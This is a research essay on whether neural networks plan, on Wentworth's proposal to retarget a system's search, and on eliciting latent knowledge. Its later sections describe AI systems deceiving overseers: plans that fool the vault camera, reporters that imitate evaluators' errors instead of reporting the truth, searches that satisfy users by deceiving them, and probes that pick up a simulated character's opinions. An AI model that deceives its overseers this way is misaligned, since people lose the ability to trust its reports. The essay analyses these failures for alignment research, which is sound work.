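Leela Chess Zero normally combines a neural network with a tree search, but the network can also choose a move without the search, by evaluating the position once. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) reports that the network has learned to consider future moves "in certain states". *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) continues this work with a version with 15 layers and about 109 million parameters. Such studies can test which activations affect the choice of move by copying them from the network's run on a slightly altered position into its run on the original, a method called *activation patching*.

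A network can look ahead in some positions without always using the result to choose its move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) argues that learned priors, the network's expectations about which moves are usual, can override its look-ahead. It also cites work in which networks solved arithmetic problems with a collection of heuristics, although a general algorithm was available. A network may therefore contain a planning process that controls only some of its choices, so researchers need to measure how often that process determines the move.

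### Planning a rhyme

Language models write one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, but a rhyming couplet is easier to write well if the writer has the last word in mind from the start. If the first line ends in "fright", a model might choose "night" before it begins the second line, or it might look for a rhyme only when it reaches the end of the line.

*Where's the Plan?* (2026) separates two kinds of evidence about planning. At some positions in the text, a probe can predict the coming rhyme from the model's activations much better than at others. The paper calls a position a "causally active planning site" only if replacing its activations with those from a different rhyme substantially redirects the ending.

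If a model writes towards a chosen rhyme, changing the rhyme should also change the words leading up to it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) tested this by steering the features for the rhyme and measuring how much of the line matched the original before the first difference. Steering changed the earlier words more than ordinary random sampling did in models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, but not in models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion. *What's the plan?* (2026) found some evidence of planning even in its smallest models, but the evidence was stronger in larger models and in those trained to follow instructions.

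In the larger models, something that represents a future word seems to influence the words before it. This isn't enough to support the planning claim. In the ring of five rooms, changing the table agent's destination from 3 to 4 changes its first move from room 1, even though the agent only looks up its moves, without comparing options. A language model could likewise have learned which phrases tend to lead to "night". To support the planning claim, an experiment would have to show that the model considers several endings, or several ways of reaching one, and chooses among them based on what it predicts.

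### What would show that a system plans

A system that doesn't plan can pass any one of these tests.

| Observation | How it could arise without planning |
|---|---|
| The system responds at once to a changed reward | It stores predictions of which states it will visit |
| A rare transition reverses the effect of a reward | It has a fixed response to where it last won |
| A probe can read its future actions | The information is there but nothing uses it |
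| Editing a represented goal changes the steps towards it | It looks up its steps in a table that takes the goal as an input |
| It does better with more time | It needs the time to work out the present situation |

The Sokoban results are persuasive because several of these observations occur together in one agent, and it is hard to explain them all in another way. A systematic experiment on evaluation is still missing. Researchers could find the predicted result of an action that the agent considers and rejects, make that result look better inside the network, and see whether the agent then chooses the action. They would also need to show that the predicted result changes with the action in roughly the way the real result does, because planning requires a structured model as well as a comparison of results.

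Changing the rules would be another good test. The Sokoban agent can see every wall, so a new wall is only a new input, and adapting to it is less impressive than a rat's detour around a barrier that it can't see from its starting point. But the agent had to learn how boxes move. Researchers could try to find where the network represents that a box stops at a wall. If changing that representation altered the agent's plans to fit the new rule across many levels, the agent would have passed something close to a test with a changed transition.

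The label "model-free" doesn't help predict the results of such experiments. Neuroscientists had usually treated the brain's reward-prediction signals in the ventral striatum as model-free, but Daw and colleagues found that these signals also reflected model-based values, especially in people whose choices reflected them too. In Sokoban, DRC agents do better than MuZero, according to Bush and colleagues, although only MuZero was designed with a planner. When He and colleagues used MuZero's learned model to plan in Breakout, its search did no better than the policy prior alone.

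## Retargeting a system's search

In the Sokoban experiments, researchers changed the route an agent took, but not its goal of getting every box onto a target. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, Wentworth proposes changing the goal itself by pointing the system's search at the system's own concept of something like "what the user intends".

Alignment researchers distinguish choosing a good goal for a system (*outer alignment*) from getting the trained system to adopt it (*inner alignment*). Inner alignment is hard because a system can do well in training while pursuing a different goal that earns the same rewards. If people could write a goal directly into the system, it wouldn't matter which goal training had produced. They would still have to choose a good goal, and Wentworth doesn't claim otherwise.

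### What the proposal assumes

Wentworth states two assumptions: trained systems develop a retargetable search, and their concepts resemble ours. These assumptions contain at least five premises that require different things to be true of the system.

| Premise | What it needs |
|---|---|
| The system picks its actions by a general search | The planning claim |
| The system holds the search's target in a part that people can replace | None of the three claims, since this is about the agent's own organisation and not its model of the world |
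| The target is in terms of the system's own concepts | The structure claim |
| Some concept, or combination of concepts, matches human values or instructions | The information claim for the match to exist, and the structure claim for the search to use it |
| People can find the search and the concept, and connect them | The structure claim, in a form that people's tools can read |

An agent can plan without having a replaceable target. Suppose another agent in the ring of five rooms has a correct list of doors and a score for each room. Room 3 scores 0, rooms 2 and 4 score 1, and rooms 1 and 5 score 2. Before each move, the agent uses the list to predict where each door leads, then goes to the room with the lower score. It stops when it reaches a room that scores 0, so it always gets to room 3 by the shortest route. The agent is planning, because it uses a model to predict the results of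 possible actions and compares them, but its goal is encoded jointly by all five scores.

To send this agent to room 5 instead, someone would have to change four of the scores, and would need a map to work out the new ones. If they changed only room 5's score, setting it to 0, the agent would go to room 5 from room 1 but would still go to room 3 from room 2.

An agent can also have a replaceable target without planning. The table agent takes its destination as an input, so anyone can send it to a different room. But it has entries for only five destinations, so it can't follow an order to avoid room 5 on the way from room 1 to room 4. The agent that searches could follow that order if someone changed the test it applies to routes. Planning matters to the proposal because people who retarget a system presumably want to give it a goal that training didn't prepare it for, and a system with only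 stored responses may have none that fit.

### Why training might produce a general search

*What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (johnswentworth, 2022) defines a general-purpose search as a process that takes in any goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that achieves it. The search doesn't have to solve every problem, or generate complete plans and test them one by one. For example, someone planning a trip to the shops finds a free hour, then picks a shop near where they will be, rather than imagining thousands of complete trips.

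A* search, a standard method for finding routes, shows how a search can be both general and efficient. For each place n that it has reached so far, it calculates

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

where g(n) is the distance travelled to n and h(n) is an estimate of the distance left. It explores the place with the lowest f(n) first. In a maze, the straight-line distance to the exit will do for h(n). One can get this estimate by *relaxing* the problem, which here means ignoring the walls and solving the much easier problem that remains. The same recipe works wherever the exit is, so someone who moves the exit doesn't have to invent a new heuristic.

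Wentworth thinks training favours such processes partly because they are compact. If the training problems are varied, one general process takes less space than many special ones. A solution that needs few of a network's parameters leaves the others free to vary, so more parameter settings implement it and training is more likely to find one. He adds that searches work best when they can call themselves on smaller problems. To plan a drive from Los Angeles to Seattle, it helps to plan one from Los Angeles to Sacramento first. A process that does this has to accept its target as an input.

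He cites people as evidence that such a process can exist. He describes a colleague who, over a couple of years, had to find housing for 13 people at two days' notice, ship books abroad by Christmas and resolve neighbours' complaints at a party. The colleague did most of these things only once, so he can't have learned a separate skill for each.

The argument from compactness is weaker than it looks, because the most compact solution isn't always a search, as with the subtraction rule for the ring of rooms. The argument from self-calling is better, because it gives a reason to expect a replaceable target as well as a search. But it applies only to the subgoals the system passes to its search. The system's overall goal might be in whatever part chooses those subgoals, and that part needn't have a replaceable target.

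### Search against heuristics

In the comments on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah writes that the systems we care about probably won't work by retargetable search. He considers retargetable search a very specific claim about how intelligence works, with only weak arguments for it. He also thinks that search takes too much computation compared with heuristics. A system that can perform 10¹⁵ operations can't consider 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might consider ten, or even a million, but then most of the work is generating those candidates.

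This objection is quite strong. If only one plan in 10¹⁰⁰ would succeed, choosing the best of a million candidates accounts for a factor of 10⁶, and the process that proposed them has to account for the other 10⁹⁴. Suppose a company's planning system generates ten ways to raise sales and picks the most profitable. If someone replaces "profit" with "benefit to the customer" at the final step, the system will pick whichever of the ten sales campaigns benefits customers most, but it won't suggest telling customers that they don't need the product.

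Wentworth replied that good heuristics depend mostly on the environment, not the goal. Straight-line distance helps in planning a route to any destination, and a busy person does well to start by finding free time, whether they are planning a meeting or a holiday. If the process that generates candidates uses heuristics like these, it will still be useful after people change the target.

Shah then separated two designs that Wentworth might have in mind. In one, the system formulates subgoals and hands each to a search subroutine. Most of the alignment work would be in whatever formulates the subgoals, and retargeting the subroutine might not help. In the other, the whole system is a single search with a single goal. Training would strongly favor building in heuristics that serve only that goal.

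Wentworth had roughly the first design in mind, where the search also calls itself to produce many of its own subgoals. He would replace only the target of the outermost call, and the system could then keep setting subgoals, but for the new target. Shah accepted that a trained system could have this design and saw no very strong reason why retargeting it would fail, though he expected that working out the details would reveal more problems. He still expected real systems to be much more closely tuned to their training, with search in a minor role.

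They also disagreed about whether someone with full access to an adult human's brain could retarget that person. Shah doubted it, but Wentworth thought it was basically possible, though the result would pursue its target single-mindedly and be quite unlike a normal person.

Another commenter raised a problem that would remain even if Wentworth were right about the design. The chess program Stockfish searches, but it is fast because it also has specialised heuristics for judging who will win, and tables of solved endgames. If someone retargeted it to have as many pawns as possible at some point in the game, the tables would be useless and the heuristics would no longer fit. A retargeted AI might likewise lose to rivals that kept their original goals. Someone replied that the AIs that matter most will be good at generalising, and that inefficient pursuit of human values would be enough if people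 could retarget all of those AIs. The objector thought the gap in efficiency could be very large and would matter even with moderate competition. I think the objection succeeds against a plan to retarget one system among many, but it doesn't show that retargeting would fail.

### Systems built to plan

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, points out that the proposal also suits systems whose programmers build in a world model and a planner. People would look for concepts in the world model and set the value of each to high, low or neutral. Because the programmers would have built in the search, the proposal wouldn't depend on training to produce one.

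This leaves the premises about concepts as uncertain as before. Byrnes lists several open problems, including which concepts should get which values and what happens to a concept when the system learns new things or considers plans unlike any in its training. People also need a way to keep the system safe before it has learned the concepts. The system's own intentions may be especially hard to read, because researchers can't find them just by showing the system some input and seeing which activations respond.

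A system with a built-in planner might not have a replaceable target either. Training fits MuZero's predicted rewards, estimated values and policy prior to one objective, so giving it a new objective would require replacing all three. Its model might also fail to distinguish things the new objective depends on, just as a value-equivalent model can treat the red and blue rooms as the same.

### Finding a concept that will serve as a target

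Wentworth expects suitable concepts to exist because of the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, which holds that many different minds learning from the same environment will arrive at much the same concepts. His example in *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025) is a gas in a box. Every collision between molecules amplifies any uncertainty about their motion, so after a short time only a few quantities, such as total energy, number of molecules and volume, still help to predict anything. Any kind of observer would benefit from tracking those quantities.

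"What the user intends" is much less clearly a natural concept than the energy of a gas. One commenter on the update argues that concepts such as love and humour depend on having a mind like ours, so they may be natural for people but not for an AI. Wentworth guessed in 2022 that a user's intentions would be easier to express in an AI's internal concepts than human values would be.

The match also has to hold for every plan that the search might find. In *The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023), Wentworth explains that a target can be approximate as long as it is never far off. Let U(x) be how good plan x really is and V(x) how good it is according to the target, and suppose the two never differ by more than ε. If v is the best plan according to V, and u is the best plan according to U, then

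U(v) ≥ V(v) − ε ≥ V(u) − ε ≥ U(u) − 2ε

The search therefore loses at most 2ε by using the wrong target. But if V is right about nearly all plans and badly wrong about a few, this bound doesn't hold, because those few may be the ones that score highest. Wentworth's example is the Soviet nail factory that made huge numbers of useless tacks when planners counted nails, and big useless lumps of metal when they weighed them. So a probe that reads a concept correctly in 99% of ordinary cases isn't good evidence that the concept would be a safe target.

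Wentworth doesn't think the basic proposal is robust enough for a superintelligence, since a slightly wrong target could be disastrous. He also expects that people would have to retarget the search repeatedly during training, perhaps before it had fully formed, to avoid getting a misaligned AI first.

### Reading only the world model

Ruthenis argues in *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* that people could align a system if they understood its world model perfectly, even if its plans and values remained opaque. They could use concepts from the model to train the system towards a better goal. They could also keep only the model and either train a new policy on it or write a search over it by hand. In these last two cases people supply the planner, so it doesn't matter whether the original system planned or where it kept its goals. The argument therefore depends much more on the structure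 claim than on the planning claim.

Ruthenis expects world models to be readable because many parts of a system have to use them. Data that many parts share needs a consistent format, and people who worked out that format could read the whole model. By contrast, each of the system's heuristics might work in its own way. He also gives a reason to expect one model instead of many small ones. If an AI plays chess with someone while arguing with them, the argument may distract the person from the game, and their style of play may reveal how they think. An AI with separate models of chess and conversation would miss these useful connections.

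He cites Wentworth's repaired regulator theorem as a reason to expect a world model at all. But the theorem allows a memory to mix everything together, as the farmer's nine marks mix rain and wind. The case for structure therefore depends on the informal argument about shared formats.

The evidence Ruthenis himself cites is mixed. Using a technique called ROME, researchers can edit a language model's weights so that it places the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model answers questions about the tower as if the tower were in Rome, but it doesn't mention the tower when asked about Rome. Ruthenis suggests that current systems may have a unified model that researchers have failed to see, or that only more capable systems need one. Both are possible, but they make his view hard to test on current systems.

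Retargeting is also difficult because a planner needs to know what its actions would do. Ruthenis divides a world model into a store of concepts and an engine that simulates events, and says that most of his arguments for readability apply to the store. People who extracted only the store would have the concepts but not the engine needed to predict the effects of actions.

Some commenters were more doubtful about the concepts. One was very optimistic about finding simple objects such as chairs in a world model, but very pessimistic about human values. Another argued that a world model may contain several rough versions of the same human concept, and that training determines which ones it contains. If so, people would have to influence how the system learns its model, because reading the finished model wouldn't be enough.

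Ruthenis's later *Research Agenda* (2025) aims to construct a world model with no agent attached, in a symbolic language that people can learn to read. This turns the structure claim from a prediction about trained systems into a design requirement. Of the agenda's three subproblems, he considers one well developed in theory, one not yet formalised, and one almost untouched. He also acknowledges that the process that builds such a powerful model might itself become a dangerous agent.

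### Redirecting a network in a maze

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues tried to redirect a real network by editing it (*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, 2023). Other researchers had used model-free reinforcement learning to train the 3.5-million-parameter network to reach a piece of cheese in a maze. During training, they always put the cheese within the 5 × 5 squares at the top right. When the cheese is elsewhere, the network sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top right corner.

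About halfway through the network, its activations form 128 grids, or *channels*, of 16 × 16 numbers each. The researchers found eleven channels that seemed to track the position of the cheese. To test this, they replaced these channels' activations with those from a different maze and checked the network's most likely move at the fork where the routes to the cheese and the corner separate. That move changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place.

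The researchers then set a single activation, out of 32,768, to 5.5. The network often went towards the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. To measure the effect, they removed the cheese and aimed the edit at each square in turn. They scored each attempt by the geometric mean of the probabilities of the n moves on the direct path:

score = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

In 13 × 13 mazes, editing one channel gave an average score of 0.647, and editing all eleven gave 0.695. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese. The edits worked less well in larger mazes and for squares far from the path to the top right corner.

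These scores don't mean that the network reached its target about two thirds of the time. On a path of ten moves with a score of 0.647, the chance of making all ten correctly is 0.647¹⁰, or about 1%. The network could still reach the target after some wrong moves, so its success rate is probably higher than 1%, but the score doesn't show how much higher.

### Whether the edit retargets a search

Mini and colleagues conclude that the network's goal representations are "redundant, distributed, and retargetable". The edit redirects the network by changing the network's record of where the cheese is, without changing what it seeks. This is closer to overwriting the room number in an agent's memory than to giving the agent a new kind of goal. The edit can target any square, but there is no obvious way to use it to make the network avoid cheese or visit two places in order.

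The researchers also recorded how the network's activations changed when they added cheese to a maze, and subtracted this difference from its activations in later runs. The network became much less likely to go to the cheese, and often behaved as if the cheese weren't there. Adding the difference did not have the opposite effect. If the difference had represented how strongly the network pursued cheese, one might have expected adding it to make the network go to the cheese more often.

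Other results suggest that heuristics control much of the network's behaviour. Using three distances in the maze, the researchers could predict with 82.4% accuracy whether the network would go to the cheese, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would. The straight-line distance to the cheese helped predict this even after they controlled for the number of steps. A search that compared complete routes by their number of steps would not also depend on the straight-line distance, though a search that had to stop early might.

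The network can follow winding paths to an edited location, which a rule like "move towards the cheese" couldn't do in most mazes. But it might do this without comparing routes, for example by ruling out dead ends layer by layer until one path remained. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the target is partly replaceable, but weak evidence that the network searches. There is better evidence that the Sokoban agent plans, but no edit replaced its overall goal. An experiment that showed both planning and a replaceable goal in one network would support Wentworth's proposal much more strongly.

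### The proposal in 2025 and 2026

At the end of 2025, retargeting the search was still Wentworth's central plan, though he described it as one of many plans that his research might help. According to *The Plan − 2025 Update*, he and his collaborator have made progress on working out which information about a physical system is worth representing. They know much less about how to represent it, and less still about how networks represent it, a question the update calls "much more wide open". People would need to answer that question before they could write a target in a network's own concepts, so by Wentworth's account, one of the proposal's main premises was still unmet three years later.

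Researchers would also have to recognise a search algorithm when they found one. *Searching for Search* points out that some search algorithms are clear examples, but the whole class may be much larger and more flexible than these suggest. If researchers looked only for something like A*, they could miss a search that worked differently.

Other researchers have turned to simpler methods. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) explains why his team at Google DeepMind moved from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely to work that they can check on today's models. He draws on Anthropic's study of Claude Sonnet's ability to tell that it is being tested, known as evaluation awareness. In that study, simple steering, which changes a model's activations in a chosen direction, worked better than more complex methods.

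Steering can be useful whether or not the model contains a search, so its success is little evidence for Wentworth's premises. The same is true of the 2026 experiments in which steering a language model's planned rhyme changed the words before the rhyme. Making a familiar behaviour more or less likely is also much easier than giving a system a new goal that it pursues competently in new situations.

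### Retargeting on the deflationary reading

If "it searches for plans that achieve X" is only an observer's description, the system has no corresponding part to replace. The observer might use the description to predict the system's behaviour perfectly, and even to calculate what a system with a different goal would do. But making this system behave that way would require changing whatever produces its behaviour, which could be thousands of separate heuristics.

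Changing a system's instructions still works on any reading of "world model", as it does for the table agent. But Wentworth's proposal is meant for a system that may have a goal other than the one in its instructions, and changing the instructions doesn't remove that goal.

Ruthenis's idea of putting a new planner on an old world model does better, because the new planner could use the transition function that Richens and colleagues recover from an agent's choices, even if nothing inside the agent corresponds to it. However, the observer has to name the states and actions in advance, so this method could recover the doors of a building but not a concept of human values that the observer couldn't specify.

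On Egan's milder view, a system's internal parts are real and replaceable, but a part may not have a single correct interpretation. This is often harmless when someone edits a belief, but it matters more when they choose a target for the system's search. Suppose a part of a network is active whenever users get what they intended, and users say they are satisfied in exactly those cases. An observer could describe the part as representing either outcome. If people make it the target of a powerful search, the search may find plans that satisfy users by deceiving them. Whether the system pursues such plans depends on how the part responds to them, which people can't learn from ordinary cases, where both descriptions fit.

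## Latent knowledge: what there must be to elicit

A plan that satisfies users by deceiving them would be less dangerous if they could ask the system what the plan would really do and rely on the answer. Getting such answers is the problem of *eliciting latent knowledge*, or ELK. Latent knowledge is information about the world that a system's internal states contain but its reports may omit. Christiano, Cotra and Xu set out the problem for the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021).

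### A diamond and a camera

Their example is a vault that protects a diamond. An AI system operates the vault's machinery, which is too complicated for people to follow, and people watch through a camera. One part of the system, the *predictor*, takes the video so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs the video that would follow. People judge many of these predicted videos, and the designers train another model to imitate their judgements. A search procedure then tries sequences of actions in the predictor and picks one whose predicted video this model rates highly.

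The video can still look good after the diamond is gone. The chosen actions might have put a fake on the pedestal, or covered the camera with a screen that shows the diamond. Extra cameras help only until the search finds actions that fool them too.

Christiano and colleagues therefore want to add a *reporter*, which reads the predictor's internal activations and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People can train it only on cases where they know the answer, and two very different reporters would answer all of those correctly. The *direct translator* finds where the diamond is from the predictor's internal state and puts this into human terms. The *human simulator* answers with whatever a person would conclude from the actions and the predicted video.

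| What happens | What the video shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody comes | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond in full view | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief tapes a crude photograph over the lens and takes the diamond | A crude photograph | No | No |
| A thief fits a perfect screen over the lens and takes the diamond | The diamond | **No** | **Yes** |

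The direct translator and the human simulator give different answers only in the perfect-screen case, which people can't label correctly. Including such cases in training by mistake makes the problem worse, because the human simulator reproduces people's errors and so scores higher than the direct translator.

### Where the planning happens

The planning in this story happens outside the predictor, in a search procedure that could be as crude as trying every sequence of actions. The predictor never ranks actions or videos. If a person came up with the plans instead, the predictor could stay the same, and people would have the same doubts about what was behind the screen.

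The search does make those doubts more serious. Suppose that out of a million possible sequences, 10 really protect the diamond, 90 fool the camera, and the rest end in a visible theft. A random sequence would fool the camera 0.009% of the time. The search chooses among the 100 that look good, so if it has no other way to tell them apart, it will fool the camera 90% of the time.

A predictor might also learn to plan internally. Christiano and colleagues treat this as a further difficulty, which they have only a rough hope of handling. Their argument doesn't need the planning claim to be true of the predictor, although the claim is true of the system as a whole.

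### Information that the predictor uses

It is less obvious whether the argument needs the structure claim. Christiano and colleagues mostly imagine the predictor as a *Bayes net*, a network of variables that specifies how the probability of each depends on others. Such a predictor might have a variable for each position in the vault, recording what is there, and the direct translator could find the diamond by checking those variables. That would be a structured model, but they chose the Bayes net as a simple test case that any solution should handle, and they expect real predictors to be messier. They are also less inclined than earlier writers to assume that the inside of a predictor would resemble a world model.

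The information claim alone is too weak, however. Let D be whether the diamond is there, X the predictor's inputs and A its activations. Once training is over, the predictor computes A from X, so

I(D; A) ≤ I(D; X)

The activations can't carry more information about this diamond than the video and the list of actions did. If the activations preserve those inputs, a powerful enough reporter could solve the case from scratch instead of reading the predictor's knowledge.

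Christiano and colleagues have no formal definition of knowledge, but their informal criteria require more than information about a fact. Some feature of the predictor's computation should reliably track the fact, and this tracking should be part of why the predictor does well. The fact should also have observable effects.

Christiano and colleagues argue that the predictor in the perfect screen example must in some sense know about the tampering, or it couldn't have predicted what the camera would show. This is convincing for the screen, which determines the picture, but less so for the diamond, which no longer affects it. If nothing the camera will ever record depends on whether the diamond is still behind the screen, a predictor can lose track of the diamond without becoming less accurate. People would then do better to ask whether the video shows what is really happening in the room.

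So the argument needs information that the predictor uses, but that information doesn't have to be stored in a part that one could edit. In the ring of five rooms, a reporter could answer questions about the doors from the table of first moves, even though no part of the table stands for a single door.

### Which translation is right

The argument also needs there to be a fact about which reporter is right. The information in the predictor can't supply this fact, because both reporters compute their answers from that same information. Christiano and colleagues looked for ways to make training favour the direct translator, and then for a case in which each would fail.

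One idea is to let a person operate the vault, tamper with the camera and label the result. Suppose the camera's software has 100 flaws that a person could discover. The operator exploits flaw 9, while an observer thinks to check only flaws 12, 17 and 90 and finds nothing wrong. The operator's label is correct, so training penalizes a reporter that imitates the observer. But it would not penalize a reporter that imitates a person who checks all 100 flaws, and that reporter would still miss tampering that relied on physics nobody understands. AI assistants could teach people more physics, but explaining what a predictor has learned may take far more computation than training the predictor.

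Another idea is to penalise complicated reporters. Suppose a human simulator needs a million numbers to describe how people reason about the vault. A direct translator for a simple predictor might need 10,000, so the penalty would favour the translator. For a predictor that models the vault atom by atom, the translator might need ten million, and the same penalty would favour the human simulator. A penalty on computing time has a similar weakness, though Christiano and colleagues thought it more promising because a direct translator can reuse work the predictor has already done.

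The approach that "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" presents as most exciting, though vague, is to examine why a reporter's answers are consistent. People expect a diamond that is in the room at minute 10 to be there at minute 11. If a strong connection links the neuron that tracks the diamond at minute 10 to the one that tracks it at minute 11, the direct translator's answers will agree for that simple reason. The human simulator's answers agree because it looks for a story that a person would find consistent. This difference could identify the direct translator, but only if the predictor has some such structure. The problem can arise without that structure, but this solution seems to need it.

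Christiano thought in 2021 that there was perhaps a 50% chance of finding a worst-case solution to the problem, meaning one that works regardless of how the predictor works internally.

### A proof about training on behaviour

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) turn part of this argument into theorems in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it gives the value the agent considers most probable. A football referee whose linesmen are right 99% of the time is honest but not truthful when he follows one of their wrong calls.

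Suppose an evaluator marks 1,000 answers and makes 10 mistakes that follow a pattern. An agent that always answers correctly scores 990, while one that imitates the evaluator scores 1,000. Friedl and colleagues prove that if the evaluator's mistakes are learnable, every agent that is optimal by the evaluator's marks imitates the evaluator and is dishonest. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, both agents score 1,000. A training method that does not favor one equally capable agent over another may then produce either.

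This last result is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It shows that perfect feedback doesn't guarantee honesty, but it doesn't show that honesty is unlikely. It also doesn't cover methods that select agents based on how they compute their answers, as most of Christiano and colleagues' proposals try to do.

Friedl and colleagues also assume that the agent and its developers describe the world with the same variables, and that each question names one of those variables, so a direct translator would have nothing to translate. Their proof therefore shows that elicitation can fail even when the agent and developers share all their concepts. They leave the case of different concepts to later work, and note that it may be hard even to define an honest answer about something that has no counterpart in the agent's model.

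### A model extracted from behaviour

Richens and colleagues offer their theorem as a way to help supervisors who know less about an environment than an agent does, a situation for which they cite Christiano and colleagues. The policy of any sufficiently capable agent determines a transition function, so people could extract this function and use it to check whether the agent's plans are safe.

In the vault, this would not give people what they need, because the observer has to name the states in advance. If the states are camera images, the result is the probability of each next image given the current image and an action, which people can already get from the predictor.

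If the states also include whether the diamond is there, the observer must give the agent goals about the real diamond, and the theorem applies only if the agent is competent at those goals. People can check this competence only when they can tell whether the diamond is real. In other cases, the agent may treat "keep the diamond on the pedestal" as "keep a diamond on camera". Its choices would then yield a transition function in which putting up a screen protects the diamond, so the observer would have extracted the same mistake the human simulator makes.

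The result would also leave out the system's own concepts. An agent that models the vault atom by atom and one that models it as a few solid objects could make the same choices, and the procedure would return the same function for both. Richens and colleagues say that their theorem doesn't support deeper claims about what an agent knows or show what an agent would have to learn about hidden variables.

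### Searching for truth in activations

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looked inside language models instead. They wanted to find what a model represents as true without telling their method which answers were true. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), turns each yes-or-no question into two statements, one that answers "Yes" and one that answers "No". A linear probe reads the model's activations for each statement and outputs the probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ that they are true. Training adjusts the probe to make the average of this quantity as small as possible:

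[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero if the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second term penalises a probe that always outputs 0.5. For probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, for 0.5 and 0.5 it is 0.25, and for 1 and 0 it is zero. Burns and colleagues expected few features other than truth to be this consistent. Since the two statements also differ in their last word, the researchers first subtracted the average activations for each ending.

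Across five models and ten sets of questions, the probes were right 71.2% of the time. The models' own answers, adjusted for bias towards one answer, were right 67.2% of the time, and probes trained on correct labels reached 83.7%. In the test most relevant to ELK, each prompt began with questions and wrong answers, meant to make the model imitate the errors. This had little effect on most models, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The probes' accuracy on that model rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%, so its activations still carried correct answers that its output no longer gave.

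This is good evidence that a model contains information it doesn't report, but *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) showed that consistency doesn't single out knowledge. For any split of the questions into two groups, the loss is zero if p⁺ is 1 and p⁻ is 0 for one group and the reverse for the other.

The proof shows only that such probes exist, so Farquhar and colleagues tested which probes training produces. They used film reviews and Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. When they added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to each prompt, the probes did no better than chance at telling whether a review was positive, and many of the CCS probes detected the added word perfectly. In another version, the prompt described a character, Alice, as an expert whose answers everyone copies, and gave her a random opinion of the review.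 The probes then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In a topic classification test, the prompt described only Alice's general views, and almost half of the CCS probes still learned her opinion of texts about companies.

The sentiment of the reviews was still visible in the activations, but the added words and opinions were more prominent. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) traces the problem to a hidden assumption in CCS. The method removes the most prominent difference between the two statements, their wording, and treats the next most prominent one as knowledge. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), Levinstein and Herrmann argue that such probes face conceptual as well as empirical obstacles.

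A method that reports Alice's opinions is a simple version of the human simulator. A person's beliefs can be as consistent under negation as the truth, so consistency can't distinguish the two. Farquhar and colleagues expect more sophisticated methods to also have trouble separating a model's knowledge from that of a character it simulates. Their prompts were rather artificial, since a text that says everyone copies Alice makes her answer the likely continuation. But representing people's opinions should help a model predict human writing even without such a prompt.

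A fairer test would use a model whose hidden knowledge researchers can check. Friedl and colleagues recommend building such models, and cite *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) as an example. They also point to the activation oracles of Karvonen and colleagues (2025), which are language models trained to explain activations. An activation oracle is a kind of reporter, so even if it gives good explanations in familiar cases, it may be producing what a person would expect to hear rather than translating the activations.

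### Criteria for belief

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for counting an internal representation as a belief. Roughly, it should be right about things the model is in a position to know (accuracy), respect logical relations such as negation (coherence), work the same way across different subjects (uniformity), and help produce the model's output (use).

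CCS selects probes only for coherence. The probe that detects "Banana" is coherent but not accurate. The probe for Alice's opinion also does badly on uniformity, since most prompts don't mention Alice. Researchers can test whether a model uses a representation by intervening on it, as they did with the board representation in Othello-GPT.

But the use criterion doesn't rule out simulated opinions, because a model that continues a story about Alice uses her opinion to predict what she will say next. The accuracy criterion can separate what people believe from what is true only on questions that people get wrong, and for those, researchers need some other way of knowing the answer. The criteria can exclude many bad candidates, but in the cases that ELK is about, a representation of the truth and a representation of what well-informed people believe could both pass every test that anyone can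 run.

### If no fact settles what the system knows

On the deflationary reading, no further fact settles whether the predictor knows that the diamond is gone, but there is still a fact about whether it is gone. So people can still want a reporter that answers truthfully, and the human simulator is still wrong in the case of the perfect screen. Friedl and colleagues prove that honest and truthful answers are the same for a sufficiently capable agent with enough information. If so, people could ask for truthful answers instead of honest ones and lose little of what they wanted.

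One reason for optimism about eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is that the predictor already seems to contain the answer, which only needs to be translated. This reason disappears if the predictor's states have no meaning beyond what observers give them, because there is then no uniquely correct translation to find. When a reporter wrongly says that the diamond is safe, there would also be no fact about whether it withheld the predictor's knowledge or the predictor had none.

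Behaviour alone often fits more than one description of what an agent believes. If an agent always gives the evaluator's opinion, an observer can say that it believes the truth and conceals it, or that it shares the evaluator's opinion and reports it honestly. Other behaviour may favour one description. If the agent says the diamond is safe but sends guards after the thief, it is more useful to say it knows about the theft. The predictor in the vault sends no guards, so its predictions are the observer's only evidence.

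Egan's milder view leaves more to elicit. Whether one of the predictor's internal states means "diamond" or "picture of a diamond" may depend on the observer's purposes, but whether that state stays active when a thief takes the diamond from behind a perfect screen is a fact about the mechanism. A reporter needs states that change when the diamond is taken, however anyone interprets them.

### Looking for an unusual cause

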